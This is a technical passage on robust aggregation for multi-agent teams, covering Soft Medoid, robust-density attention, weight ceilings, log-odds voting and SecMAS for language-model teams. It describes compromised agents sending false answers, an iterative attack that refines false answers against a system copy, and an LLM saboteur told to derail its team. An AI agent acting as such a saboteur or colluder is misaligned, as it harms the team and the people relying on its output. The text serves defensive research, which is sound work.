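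If most senders are honest, this ratio shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows. The message grows only linearly, so its contribution to the aggregate goes to zero. If exactly half of the senders are compromised, all weights are equal and the aggregate is $p/2$, which grows without bound as $p$ grows. Geisler and colleagues also prove the result for honest messages that differ from one another.

The breakdown point is the same at every finite temperature, but the damage an attacker can do below it grows with $T$. With four honest messages at 0, one attacker can move the aggregate by up to $0.028\,T$, which is 0.28 at $T = 10$ and 2.8 at $T = 100$ if the receiver accepts a message of length 36. The Soft Medoid approaches the plain mean as $T$ grows and the medoid as $T$ approaches zero. In a simulation with 50 points, Geisler and colleagues found that a high temperature beat the medoid when the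 outliers were very far away, because it averaged the clean points, but did worse when many outliers lay fairly close.

The temperature must also suit the size of the team, because $D_i$ is a sum. If one sender is at distance $D$ from $n - 1$ others that agree, its weight is smaller than each of theirs by a factor of $e^{(n-2)D/T}$. In a team of 20, the scout's weight at $T = 10$ would be less than one in a billion. With two senders, the two distances are equal, so each weight is 0.5 at any temperature.

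### When honest senders are split

The Soft Medoid tightly limits an attacker's influence when the honest messages are close together, but it can do worse than a plain mean when they are spread out. Suppose two honest senders report 0, two report 10, and the fifth sender is compromised. With $T = 10$, the aggregate is 2.0 if the fifth sender reports 0 and 8.0 if it reports 10. The compromised sender can therefore move the aggregate by 6, compared with 2 under a plain mean. If messages must lie between 0 and 10, constrained softmax with a ceiling of 0.4 would limit the move to 4.

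Capping the Soft Medoid's weights would not help here, because no sender has a weight above 0.27. The attacker gains influence by making one honest pair look central and the other remote. This shifts weight between honest senders, which violates condition 3 of the $2cR$ bound. As the temperature approaches zero, the attacker can move the aggregate by the full 10.

A designer can also combine message content with attention. Geisler and colleagues give a weighted version in which each sender starts with a weight $a_i$, and

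$$w_i \propto a_i \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j a_j \|v_j - v_i\|\Big) .$$

This aggregate stays bounded if the compromised senders together start with less weight than the honest ones. Plain softmax attention cannot ensure that, but constrained softmax can if $c$ is below $1/(2k)$, where $k$ is the number of compromised senders. The final weights may still exceed $c$, and the problem with split teams remains. The starting weights turn the sum of distances into an average, so in a team of five with equal starting weights, a temperature of 2 in this version has the same effect as 10 in the original.

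### Results on graphs and in shared learning

In the graph experiments, networks classified scientific papers by topic using citation links, and the attacker could add or delete links. Geisler and colleagues measured robustness with randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and certifies, with high probability, how many changes the combined prediction can withstand. The certification score in the table adds up the share of papers classified correctly and certified at each number of changes. All rows use the Cora ML dataset and graph diffusion, which gives each node more neighbors.

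| Aggregation | Certification score | Added links withstood, on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 1.98 | 0.25 | 83.5% |
| Median of each coordinate | 2.38 | 0.41 | 80.1% |
| Medoid | 4.05 | 0.73 | 72.4% |
| Soft Medoid, $T = 1$ | 4.31 | 0.66 | 82.3% |
| Soft Medoid, $T = 0.5$ | 5.07 | 0.79 | 79.5% |
| Soft Medoid, $T = 0.2$ | 5.60 | 0.89 | 77.0% |

At $T = 1$ the network more than doubled its certification score and lost about one point of accuracy. Lower temperatures reduced accuracy further but increased robustness, which peaked at about $T = 0.2$. Even at that peak, the average correct prediction was certified against less than one added link. On a second dataset, Citeseer, accuracy fell only from 71.0% for an ordinary graph network to 70.2% at $T = 0.2$.

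The Soft Medoid helped most at nodes with many neighbors, and Geisler and colleagues suspect that a handful of inputs is too few to separate outliers from clean data. A receiver with five senders has only a handful. They also found that greater robustness to added links came with less robustness to altered node attributes, although they describe another setting that improves the latter. Computing the pairwise distances also takes time. One training pass on Cora ML took 41 milliseconds with the Soft Medoid and 5 without it, though a team of five has only ten distances to compute.

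In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues applied the rule to groups of learning agents. Each agent learns the same kind of task, such as making a simulated cheetah run, in its own environment. It sends its network parameters to its neighbors, which combine them with their own after every update. In tests with eight agents, an attacker tried to teach one agent a harmful policy by replacing the parameters that another agent sent. Agents using the Soft Medoid earned the highest average reward both without an attack and under two kinds of attack, while the performance of the plain medoid deteriorated.

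Those attacks targeted averaging and the coordinate-wise median, and Bhowmick and colleagues leave adaptive attacks designed against the Soft Medoid to later work. The network was also so sparse that four of the eight agents combined their own parameters with those of only one neighbor, and the Soft Medoid of two inputs is their plain average. The setting suits the method because agents that learn similar tasks have a reason to end up with similar parameters, but teammates with different views of one battlefield have no such reason to send similar messages.

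### Attention from robust density estimates

Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, keep the query and keys but reduce the weight of unusual inputs. They start from the fact that, when all keys have the same length, softmax attention is a standard form of regression. It estimates a query's value as a weighted average of the keys' values, using a Gaussian kernel that gives more weight to keys closer to the query. The denominator of this average estimates how densely the keys lie around the query. Ordinary density estimation counts every key equally, which makes it sensitive to outliers.

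Their first method, RKDE, works as follows:

1. Rescale the keys to the same length and compute the kernel $K(q, k_j)$ between the query and each key.
2. Give each key a factor $\omega_j$ that is smaller the further the key lies from the estimated density of all the keys.
3. Compute a second factor $\omega'_j$ in the same way from each key joined to its value.
4. Combine the values as

$$z = \frac{\sum_j \omega'_j \, K(q, k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_j \omega_j \, K(q, k_j)} .$$

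The factors and the density depend on each other, so an exact solution needs repeated updates, but Han and colleagues found one update accurate enough. The loss function determines how the factor changes with distance. With the Huber loss, the factor stays constant up to a threshold and then falls in inverse proportion to the distance. With the Hampel loss, it falls to zero for large distances. These distances are between kernel functions, not raw keys, and they level off once a key is far from the rest, so a very remote key gets about the same factor as a moderately remote one.

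The second method, SPKDE, multiplies the estimated density by a number $\beta$ above 1. It then gives each key a factor, with the factors summing to 1, so that the weighted density is as close as possible to the scaled one. This favors keys in crowded regions. If four keys nearly coincide and a fifth is far away, the fifth gets a factor of $0.5 - 0.3\beta$, which is 0.2 at $\beta = 1$, 0.05 at $\beta = 1.5$, and zero once $\beta$ reaches about 1.67. A scout with an unusual key would lose its weight in the same way, however well the key matched the query.

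Neither method implies a ceiling. The numerator and denominator use different factors, so the senders' coefficients may not sum to 1, and the proof of the $2cR$ bound does not apply.

The third method, median-of-means attention, draws several random blocks of inputs. It averages the kernel between the query and each block's keys, then applies ordinary attention only within the block whose average is the median. In the classical version, the blocks do not overlap, so one bad input can spoil only one block.

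In a small team, the result depends heavily on how the senders are grouped into blocks. In the running example, the scores are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. If each sender forms its own block, the median block is a sender with a score of 1, and the receiver ignores the scout's message. Han and colleagues use overlapping blocks, each with 80% of the length of the full sequence in their language experiments. With five blocks that each leave out one sender, the median block contains the top scorer and gives it a weight of 0.92, up from 0.88 under softmax. This keeps the scout's message, but an attacker with the top score would get the same weight.

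Han and colleagues tested all three methods on image classification and language modeling. Two standard image attacks, FGSM and PGD, changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The text attack replaced selected keywords with the meaningless word "AAA". Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Attention | Image accuracy, clean | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Text perplexity, clean | With swapped words |
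|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 72.2% | 52.6% | 41.8% | 34.3 | 74.6 |
| RKDE (Huber) | 72.8% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.3 | 55.7 |
| SPKDE | 73.2% | 56.0% | 44.5% | 32.2 | 55.0 |
| Median of means | 71.9% | 55.8% | 43.8% | 34.7 | 52.1 |

The two density methods improved on softmax even without an attack. Median of means did slightly worse on clean data because it discards part of the input, and it lowered accuracy on three of five time-series datasets. Under the image attacks, the gains were only two to four points, and SPKDE still lost almost 29 points to PGD. The gains were much larger on text, where swapping in an odd word also resembles a corrupted sender more closely than a tiny change to every pixel does.

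None of the methods adds parameters to the model. Median of means was nearly as fast as ordinary attention and used about as much memory. SPKDE solves an optimization problem at every layer, and Han and colleagues left it out of their speed comparison because it needed so much computation.

### When disagreement is the information

Whether a lone dissenter is probably lying depends on how often honest senders disagree with everyone else. Suppose 1% of senders are compromised and always send an outlier. In a team whose sensors all watch the same scene, an honest sender might be the lone dissenter in one message out of 1,000, so only 9% of lone dissenting messages would be honest. In a team that spreads out to search, an honest sender might be the lone dissenter in one message out of ten, so 91% would be honest.

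Comparing messages suits teams whose members observe the same things. If three cars at a junction report a pedestrian and a fourth reports an empty road, the fourth is probably faulty. But when only one car can see around a corner, the others' messages can't be used to check its report. A contradiction between a message and the receiver's own observations is a separate kind of evidence.

Trained agents may make the problem worse by sending messages close to zero when they have little to report, as CommNet's did. In the scout example, the four zeros may mean "I have seen nothing", but the Soft Medoid treats them as four messages that disagree with the scout's. A designer can reduce this error by letting senders abstain and leaving abstainers out of the distance calculations. The scout would then get all the weight if nobody else had anything to report. An attacker would too in the same situation,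 so the weights would still need a ceiling.

Training can't fully repair the loss either, because different reports can produce the same aggregate. When four senders report 0, the Soft Medoid gives an aggregate of 0.12 whether the fifth sender, the scout, reports 10 or about 0.74. A policy could learn to react to 0.12, since the aggregate would be 0 if all five reported 0, but it couldn't tell from the aggregate whether the scout's report was strong or weak. If the scout's weight stayed at a ceiling of 0.4, the two reports would produce aggregates of 4 and about 0.3.

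### Comparing answers in language-model teams

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, apply the same principle to teams of language models. In their setting, a manager gives one subtask to a group of agents with the same role and has to settle on one answer. Their rule, SecMAS, assumes that at most $f$ of the $m$ agents are malicious:

1. Turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
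2. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of answers.
3. Score each answer by the sum of its similarities to its $m - f - 2$ closest neighbors.
4. Use the answer with the highest score.

The number of neighbors limits what colluders can achieve by copying one another. In a group of ten with two colluders, each answer has six neighbors. At most one of a malicious answer's neighbors can come from the other colluder, so at least five must be honest answers.

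The guarantee rests on an assumption about the honest agents. For every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, each honest answer must have a similarity above $1 - \epsilon$ to the correct answer with probability greater than $1 - e^{-\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, where $\sigma$ describes how widely honest answers scatter. The selected answer then has a similarity to the correct one of more than

$$1 - C^2\epsilon, \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m - f - 2}{m - 2f - 1}} ,$$

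with probability greater than $1 - m\,e^{-\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. A second theorem limits how similar the selected answer can be to one that the attacker wants. That limit is useful only if the attacker's answer is itself far from the correct one.

With $m = 10$ and $f = 2$, $C^2$ is about 10. Guaranteeing a similarity of 0.5 with 95% probability then requires each honest answer to exceed a similarity of 0.95 with 99.5% probability. The formula applies only when $m$ is at least $2f + 2$, so it gives no guarantee for a group of five with two malicious members, even though most of its members are honest.

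SecMAS did better in experiments than these bounds guarantee. Wang and colleagues built 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and tested groups of ten agents, including one group with two malicious agents. Their attack drafts false answers, tries them on a copy of the system and revises them for up to 15 rounds. It succeeded in up to 100% of tasks against other ways of combining answers, but its success rate against SecMAS was close to zero, even when the attacker knew the rule and had read the honest answers. They also report that SecMAS performed about as well as the other rules when nobody attacked.

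One of the rules that failed, DecentLLMs, also uses a robust statistic. Several language models grade each answer, and the manager combines their grades with a geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the grades). An attacker with full knowledge still succeeded in at least 90% of tasks in every field. The median protects against a few bad graders, but here the false answers persuaded honest graders.

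All agents in a group received the same subtask, and Wang and colleagues kept only tasks whose reference answer a second model had confirmed. Honest agents could therefore be expected to agree. In a team with one scout, most honest members don't know the answer, so the assumption behind both theorems fails. If four of five agents give the same uninformed answer and $f = 1$, SecMAS selects that answer and discards the scout's.

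## Choosing the ceiling when one teammate may know the answer

A ceiling keeps the scout's message at a reduced weight, whereas a rule that discards dissenters would discard that message entirely. The best ceiling depends on how much more the scout knows than its teammates and how likely it is to be compromised. For a yes-or-no decision, a designer can calculate it from those two quantities.

### The best weights for independent votes

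Suppose every sender votes for one of two options, exactly one of which is right. Sender $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the two options are equally likely beforehand, and the senders' errors are independent. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the most accurate rule is then a weighted majority vote with the weights

$$w_i = \ln \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} .$$

The result follows from Bayes' rule. A vote from sender $i$ multiplies the odds in favor of its option by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. For independent votes these factors multiply, so the receiver should add their logarithms as weights and choose the option with the larger total. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, call this the log-odds rule. A sender that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A sender that is right less often gets a negative weight, so the receiver should count its vote for the other option.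 As $p_i$ approaches 1, the weight grows without limit, so a sender that is nearly always right can outvote a team of any fixed size.

An attention receiver needs shares that sum to 1. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2021) computes each voter's share by dividing that voter's log-odds of being right by the total for all voters. In its example, two experts are right 90% of the time and three other voters are right 60% of the time. Each expert gets a share of 0.39 and each of the others gets 0.07, and the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. For the same five voters, *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) gives an accuracy of 90% for following one expert and 87.7% for an equal vote. The weaker voters improve the weighted vote because they break the tie when the experts disagree.

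A ceiling of 0.4 would not change these shares. Any ceiling above 0.25 would leave every decision the same, because the two experts together would still hold more than half the weight. So a ceiling need not worsen decisions in a team with two equally good experts, as it does in a team with only one.

### One expert and four others

In a hypothetical team, one expert is right 95% of the time and four other senders are each right 60% of the time. The expert's log-odds are 2.94 and each of the others' are 0.41, so the expert's best share of the weight is 0.64. The receiver gives the expert as much weight as the ceiling allows, up to that share, and splits the rest equally among the others.

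With a share above 1/2, the expert outvotes the other four together. Between 1/3 and 1/2 it wins if at least one of them agrees with it. Below 1/3 it needs two supporters, as it would in an equal vote. For the middle range, the team is right if the expert is right and at least one other sender is too, or if the expert is wrong and all four others are right:

$$0.95\,(1 - 0.4^4) + 0.05 \times 0.6^4 = 0.932 .$$

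If an attacker controls the expert and makes it always vote for the wrong option, only the second case remains, with a probability of $0.6^4 = 0.130$. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

| Ceiling | Team is right, expert honest | Team is right, expert always lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or more (ties go to the expert) | 95.0% | 0% |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | 93.2% | 13.0% |
| Below 1/3 | 80.4% | 47.5% |

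Now let $q$ be the probability that the expert is compromised. The middle range beats the top one when what it saves under attack outweighs what it loses otherwise, that is, when

$$0.130\,q > 0.018\,(1 - q),$$

which holds for $q$ above about 12%. Setting the middle and bottom rows equal in the same way gives about 27%. Above that level, the receiver does best to treat the expert like everyone else.

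When the expert is honest, moving from the top row to the middle one loses only 1.8 points, while the next step loses 12.8. Abramowitz and Mattei give an example with a similar pattern, in which five experts are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Under the best weights, the 90% expert decides alone, so the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for an equal vote. They then let a judge that is right only 60% of the time set the weights. The judge rates each expert by how often that expert would agree with it, which makes the experts look more alike. The best expert's share of the weight drops to about 0.45, so the other four can overrule it if they all agree, but the group is still right 89.8% of the time.

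How much a ceiling lowers accuracy depends on what the other senders do when they have no information. If the four others in the illustration guess at random, a ceiling in the middle range lowers the team's accuracy to 89.4%, and one in the bottom range lowers it to 66.9%. If they send zeros instead, the aggregate has the same sign as the expert's vote under any ceiling, so the team is right 95% of the time when the expert is honest and never when it lies. The ceiling still shrinks the aggregate, which matters if the receiver weighs the aggregate against its own observation.

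The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose the four others all rely on one shared sensor that is right 60% of the time, so they always vote alike. With any ceiling below 1/2, they outvote the expert whenever they disagree, and the team is right 60% of the time whether the expert is honest or not. The ceiling is worth having only if $q$ exceeds 37%, three times the earlier threshold.

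### The ceiling implied by a chance of compromise

Theorems about this kind of voting usually assume that all voters want the group to find the right answer. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) states this assumption and notes that it rules out malicious actors. The log-odds rule does not need this assumption if the receiver adjusts each sender's accuracy for the chance that the sender is compromised.

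Suppose a sender is compromised with probability $q$ and then always votes for the wrong option. If it is honest, it is right with probability $p$. From the receiver's point of view, its vote is right with probability $(1-q)p$, which can never exceed $1 - q$. Its weight should therefore satisfy

$$w \le \ln \frac{1-q}{q},$$

however sure the sender sounds. A claim of complete certainty from a teammate with a 10% chance of being compromised deserves no more weight than the vote of an honest sender that is right 90% of the time.

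| Chance of compromise | Largest log-odds weight | Equivalent number of honest 60% senders | Largest share against four such senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.60 | 11.3 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 7.3 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 5.4 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 3.4 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 2.1 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The thresholds of 12% and 27% come from the same formula. The expert's adjusted log-odds are $\ln\frac{0.95(1-q)}{1-0.95(1-q)}$. The expert should lose its power to decide alone when these fall to the combined log-odds of four ordinary senders, and it should become an ordinary voter when they fall to the combined log-odds of two. For an expert that is never wrong when honest, the thresholds rise to about 16% and 31%.

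Others have limited the weights for different reasons. Abramowitz and Mattei say that unbounded weights may be impractical, since a judge who is nearly certain about one expert could outweigh all the other judges. Romaniega Sancho keeps every weight between 1 and a maximum $W$, so that no voter loses its vote, and allows for errors in measuring competence. In a team of five, these bounds limit the largest share to $W/(W+4)$, so a ceiling of 0.4 corresponds to $W \approx 2.7$.

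The right $q$ is the probability of compromise given the message the receiver just received. Attackers will claim to be certain more often than honest teammates do. Like a lone dissenting message, a claim of certainty is more suspicious the less often honest senders make it. If honest senders almost never claim certainty, the receiver should ignore the claim or even count it against the option it supports.

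A compromised sender does less harm if it votes at random, as a broken sensor might, than if it always votes wrongly. In the random case, a sender's vote is right with probability $(1-q)p + q/2$, and the limit rises to $\ln\frac{2-q}{q}$. At $q = 10\%$ this is 2.94 instead of 2.20.

### When any teammate can pose as the expert

So far the attacker has controlled the expert, but it may just as well control one of the other four senders. Suppose each of the five independently has a 10% chance of being compromised. The expert's adjusted accuracy is then 85.5%, and the others' is only 54%. Under the ordinary log-odds rule, the expert's best share surprisingly rises from 0.64 to 0.73, because the same chance of compromise reduces the weight of weak evidence by a larger proportion than that of strong evidence.

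That advice holds only if the weights stay as the designer set them. In an attention system, a compromised sender can raise its score and take the weight meant for the expert. The next table shows how often the team is right when one of the four ordinary senders always lies. In the last column, the liar also outscores the expert, but when the ceiling is below 1/2, constrained softmax gives both of them a weight equal to the ceiling.

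| Ceiling | Liar keeps its ordinary weight | Liar poses as the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | 88.9% | 61.6% |
| Below 1/3 | 62.6% | 62% |

In the first column, a ceiling only lowers the team's accuracy. If the attacker takes over one of the five teammates at random and cannot change that teammate's weight, the team is right 76.0% of the time when the expert alone decides, 73.7% in the middle range and 59.6% in an equal vote.

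In the second column, the liar wins every time without an effective ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.4, the liar and the expert cancel each other out whenever the expert is right, and the other three senders decide by majority. Let $Q$ be the probability that one of the five senders, chosen uniformly at random, is compromised and poses as the expert. The middle range is best when $Q$ is between about 3% and 62%.

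Knowing that the expert is trustworthy is not enough to justify an unlimited weight, because the receiver assigns the weight to a message, and someone else may have sent it. If the expert's identity is fixed before deployment and the receiver checks it by signature, the first column applies and the expert can safely have more weight.

### Language-model teams that dilute their experts

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to an expert when a team decides through discussion how much weight to give each member. Each team had four language models, which first gave their own answers and then discussed the question for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each model then answered again, and the majority answer became the team's.

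Three of the tasks came from research on human groups. In two, the team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon or a yacht fire. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president, and the facts everybody shares point to the wrong one. The researchers gave one model all the expert information and, in some runs, told the whole team which model that was. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small and now old. The table gives the error of the final ranking, so lower is better.

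| Task | Expert alone | Team of four experts | Team with one expert, identity revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so the damage came from mixing one expert with three non-experts rather than from discussion itself. Telling the team who the expert was barely helped on the two survival tasks, even though the others were instructed in the prompt to adopt the expert's ranking and not to average. An automatic search for better prompts reduced the team's error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but only by adding an instruction to copy the expert exactly. The expert alone had an error of 13.6 in that comparison.

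Pappu and colleagues also tested teams on 100 questions from each of five machine-learning benchmarks. Some teams included stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In these tests, the best-informed model differed from question to question. The last column shows the score of an ideal team that always picks a right answer if any member has one.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not mentioned | Team, expert revealed | At least one member right |
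|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's headline gaps of 6.3% to 41.1% compare teams that were not told who the expert was with that ideal, not with their best single model. Once the researchers revealed the expert, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, and the gap to the ideal shrank to between 3.7% and 24.2%. Deployed teams would not have this help, because the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking who did best on it.

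Larger teams fell further short of their expert on the human tasks. Across teams of two, four and eight members, the correlation between team size and this shortfall was between 0.32 and 0.59, including when the team knew who the expert was. In transcripts of the moon and student tasks, teams did better when non-experts yielded to the expert and worse when they proposed a middle position. The yacht task showed the same pattern, but it was too weak to be significant.

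The sabotage test used the two survival tasks, without any expert. The researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly. The teams' error hardly rose. Pappu and colleagues hypothesize that the tendency to compromise, which weakens an expert's influence, also weakens a saboteur's. They ran only three trials per condition, and no experiment varied this tendency and measured its effect on both experts and saboteurs.

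None of these teams had a weight ceiling during discussion, since any member could adopt another's answer outright. Members had equal weight only in the final vote. The results are therefore a reason to check how much weight a team gives its expert before adding a ceiling. If that weight is already too low, a ceiling of 0.4 may never take effect. The saboteur had no special standing in these teams. Teammates who believed an attacker was the expert would have had the opposite instruction, to copy its ranking exactly, and the paper does not test that case.

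### Caps on delegated votes

Voting theorists have studied a similar cap in liquid democracy, where people can give their vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia ask in *Liquid Democracy* when this leads to better decisions than having everyone vote directly. In their model, voters delegate only to neighbors who are more competent by at least a fixed amount, so every transfer makes that vote more likely to be correct.

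Even so, delegation can make the group worse. Suppose one person is right 4/5 of the time, and everyone else knows that person and is right 2/3 of the time. If the others all delegate to that person, the group is right 80% of the time at any size. If everyone votes, the group's chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. The log-odds rule gives the better voter a weight of $\ln 4$, twice the $\ln 2$ it gives each of the others, so that voter has a tiny share of the total weight in a large group.

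Kahng and colleagues set two requirements for a mechanism. It must do no harm, meaning its worst loss compared with direct voting goes to zero as the group grows, and it must have a lasting positive gain in at least some large groups. They prove that no local mechanism, in which each voter decides by looking only at its neighbors, can meet both. Individual voters can't see when one person is collecting everybody's votes. Two later papers, *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) and *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026), keep versions of both requirements.

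Their own mechanism, GreedyCap, avoids the problem with central coordination:

1. Find the remaining voter whom the most remaining voters consider more competent.
2. Let those voters delegate to that person, up to a cap of $C$ votes including the person's own.
3. Remove everyone involved and repeat.

According to Zhang and Grossi, the cap works because it limits how many votes can be delegated to one person. That person's mistakes then affect fewer votes, so independent errors can still cancel out.

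The guarantee needs a cap that grows with the number of voters $n$, but more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. For a million voters, the square root of the natural logarithm is only 3.7. The theorem describes very large groups and doesn't specify a cap for a team of five. It also requires every voter's competence to stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Kahng and colleagues show why with an example in which all but two voters are always right or always wrong, and their votes nearly cancel out. The remaining two are right 1/3 and 2/3 of the time. If both vote, the group is right with probability 7/9, but if the weaker one delegates to the stronger, which a cap of two votes allows, the probability drops to 2/3.

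The theorem doesn't cover a scout that is certain to be right, and it assumes that voters make honest mistakes but never lie. It still supports a ceiling, because limiting the most popular sender in a large team of moderately good senders improves accuracy even if no one is hostile.

### Guarantees against any adversary

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) drops the assumption of independent errors and the need for a probability of attack. In its model, $n$ experts vote yes or no, and $k$ of them are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest votes and work together. The honest experts are all equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The goal is to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the extra error compared with somebody who knows which experts are honest and how their votes depend on each other.

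If the error is the distance between the stated probability and the truth, the best rule is the truncated mean. It drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest votes and averages the rest. The rule is optimal as long as the adversaries' share $\gamma = k/n$ is small enough. When yes and no are equally likely and the honest experts are right with probability $p$ in both cases, the paper's conditions reduce to

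$$(1 - \gamma)\,p \ge \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

The limit on adversaries is the point at which the adjusted log-odds of a randomly chosen expert reach zero. A team can tolerate up to four adversaries in nine if its experts are right 90% of the time, but only one in six if they are right 60% of the time. In the second case, one adversary in a team of five is too many. Beyond the limit, the best rule is to ignore the votes.

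Within the limit, the worst-case regret for 90% experts is moderate, at 0.13 with one adversary in five and 0.30 with two in five, whatever the size of the group. But the designer has to know $k$, and Guo and Kong report that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in the estimate of $k$.

One experiment tested the rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 pictures to decide whether a picture belonged to one class. When the added adversaries always voted against the honest majority, a random version of the truncated mean and a plain majority vote both stayed at about 96% accuracy, while following one randomly chosen classifier did badly. With a few adversaries that voted at random, plain averaging beat the robust rule designed for squared error, which was too conservative.

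All of this assumes equally accurate experts. Guo and Kong prove a negative result for a team with one scout, where one expert knows the answer, the other honest experts know nothing, and all report probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, a single adversary makes a 50:50 guess the best possible rule, however many honest experts there are. The adversary only has to claim certainty in the opposite answer. The receiver then gets one certain yes, one certain no and uninformative reports from everyone else, and it would get the same reports if the scout and the adversary swapped roles.

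With $m$ possible answers, it takes $m - 1$ adversaries to hide the right one completely, but fewer can still do harm. If $k$ adversaries each back a different wrong answer with the same certainty as the informed agent, the receiver has $k + 1$ equally credible claims and can't expect to be right more than $1/(k+1)$ of the time. In a game with 20 actions and one informed agent, one adversary therefore limits the team to 50% accuracy, compared with 5% for a blind guess.

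No ceiling can improve on these limits, because they apply to every rule that uses only the messages. The 61.6% in the earlier table was possible because the three other honest senders knew a little. When they know nothing, the designer needs evidence from outside the exchange, such as a sender's record, which can be used to adjust that sender's ceiling.

### A procedure for choosing c

1. **Find the feasible range.** The ceiling can't go below $1/n$ for the smallest number of senders the receiver may hear, unless the design includes a slot or a reserved share. If $k$ colluders are a concern, it has to stay below $1/(2k)$.

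2. **Measure accuracy with honest teammates.** Record how often each sender's message points to the right action, separately for situations with and without a scout. Keep the messages of one moment together, because accuracy figures for single senders do not show whether they all fail at once.

3. **List the ceilings that matter.** With one expert and $n - 1$ equal senders, the expert wins with $j$ supporters if its share exceeds
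$$\frac{n - 1 - 2j}{2\,(n - 1 - j)} .$$
For ten senders, the boundaries are 0.50, 0.44, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.10. Between two boundaries the votes come out the same. For messages that are not simple votes, the designer has to try a grid of ceilings on recorded episodes instead.

4. **Estimate the chance of an attack and its cost.** Assume that a compromised sender will pose as the best-informed one, unless something prevents it from raising its score. A rough range for $Q$ is enough if one ceiling is best throughout it.

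5. **Compare expected losses.** At $Q = 5\%$, the illustrative team is right 90.3% of the time with a ceiling above 1/2, 91.1% in the middle range and 79.3% below 1/3. At $Q = 1\%$, the expert should keep its full weight if all errors are equally bad. But if an error under attack costs more than about 3.4 times as much as an ordinary one, the middle range is better even then. Attackers can choose their moment, so a higher cost is often realistic.

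6. **Pick a value inside the best range.** A lower ceiling gives a smaller influence bound $2cR$, but a value right at a boundary can tip over when the other senders' weights are slightly unequal. For the team of five, 0.4 leaves room on both sides.

7. **Check the lone scout separately.** An average over all episodes can hide a large loss in the few where only one sender knows the answer. If that loss is unacceptable and so is the risk of a higher ceiling, changing $c$ won't solve the problem. A second informed sender would do more. With two senders right 95% of the time and three right 60% of the time, any ceiling between 1/4 and 1/2 leaves an honest team at 96.4%, and if one of the two always lies, the team is still right 61.6% of the time instead of 13.0%.

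## Raising a teammate's ceiling when there is evidence it can be trusted

A common ceiling makes sense only while the receiver cannot tell which senders are more trustworthy. If it has evidence about one sender, it can give that sender a separate ceiling. The evidence can come from the sender's past messages or from comparing its messages with what the receiver and its neighbors observe.

### Separate ceilings

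Constrained softmax also works with a different ceiling $c_i$ for each sender. Sender $i$ can then move the aggregate by at most $2c_iR$. Suppose the scout in the running example has earned a ceiling of 0.6, and the other four senders have ceilings of 0.2 each.

| | Common ceiling of 0.4 | Scout 0.6, others 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate without an attack | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Aggregate when sender 5 scores 9 and sends −1 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
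| Most that the scout can move the aggregate | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Most that any other sender can move it | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With separate ceilings, the receiver keeps walking east during the attack, but a compromised scout could do 50% more harm than before.

A sender's message must not change anyone else's ceiling. Otherwise a compromised sender could lower the ceilings of honest teammates, and the $2c_iR$ bound would fail. The ceilings must also add up to at least 1, unless an empty slot or the receiver's own observation can take the remaining weight.

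### Credit from past messages

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarize a method that lets a rater gain influence by building a good record. They studied recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. Sellers have a motive to corrupt these predictions, and one attacker can often rate under many names.

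Their algorithm, the Influence Limiter, keeps an account for every rater:

1. When a rater rates an item, the software records how far the rating moves the prediction for a particular user.
2. If that user later rates the item too, the software calculates how much the move reduced or increased the prediction error.
3. The rater's credit is the sum of all its reductions minus all its increases, plus a small starting allowance.
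4. On the next item, the software shrinks the rater's effect until even the worst outcome would cost no more than this credit.
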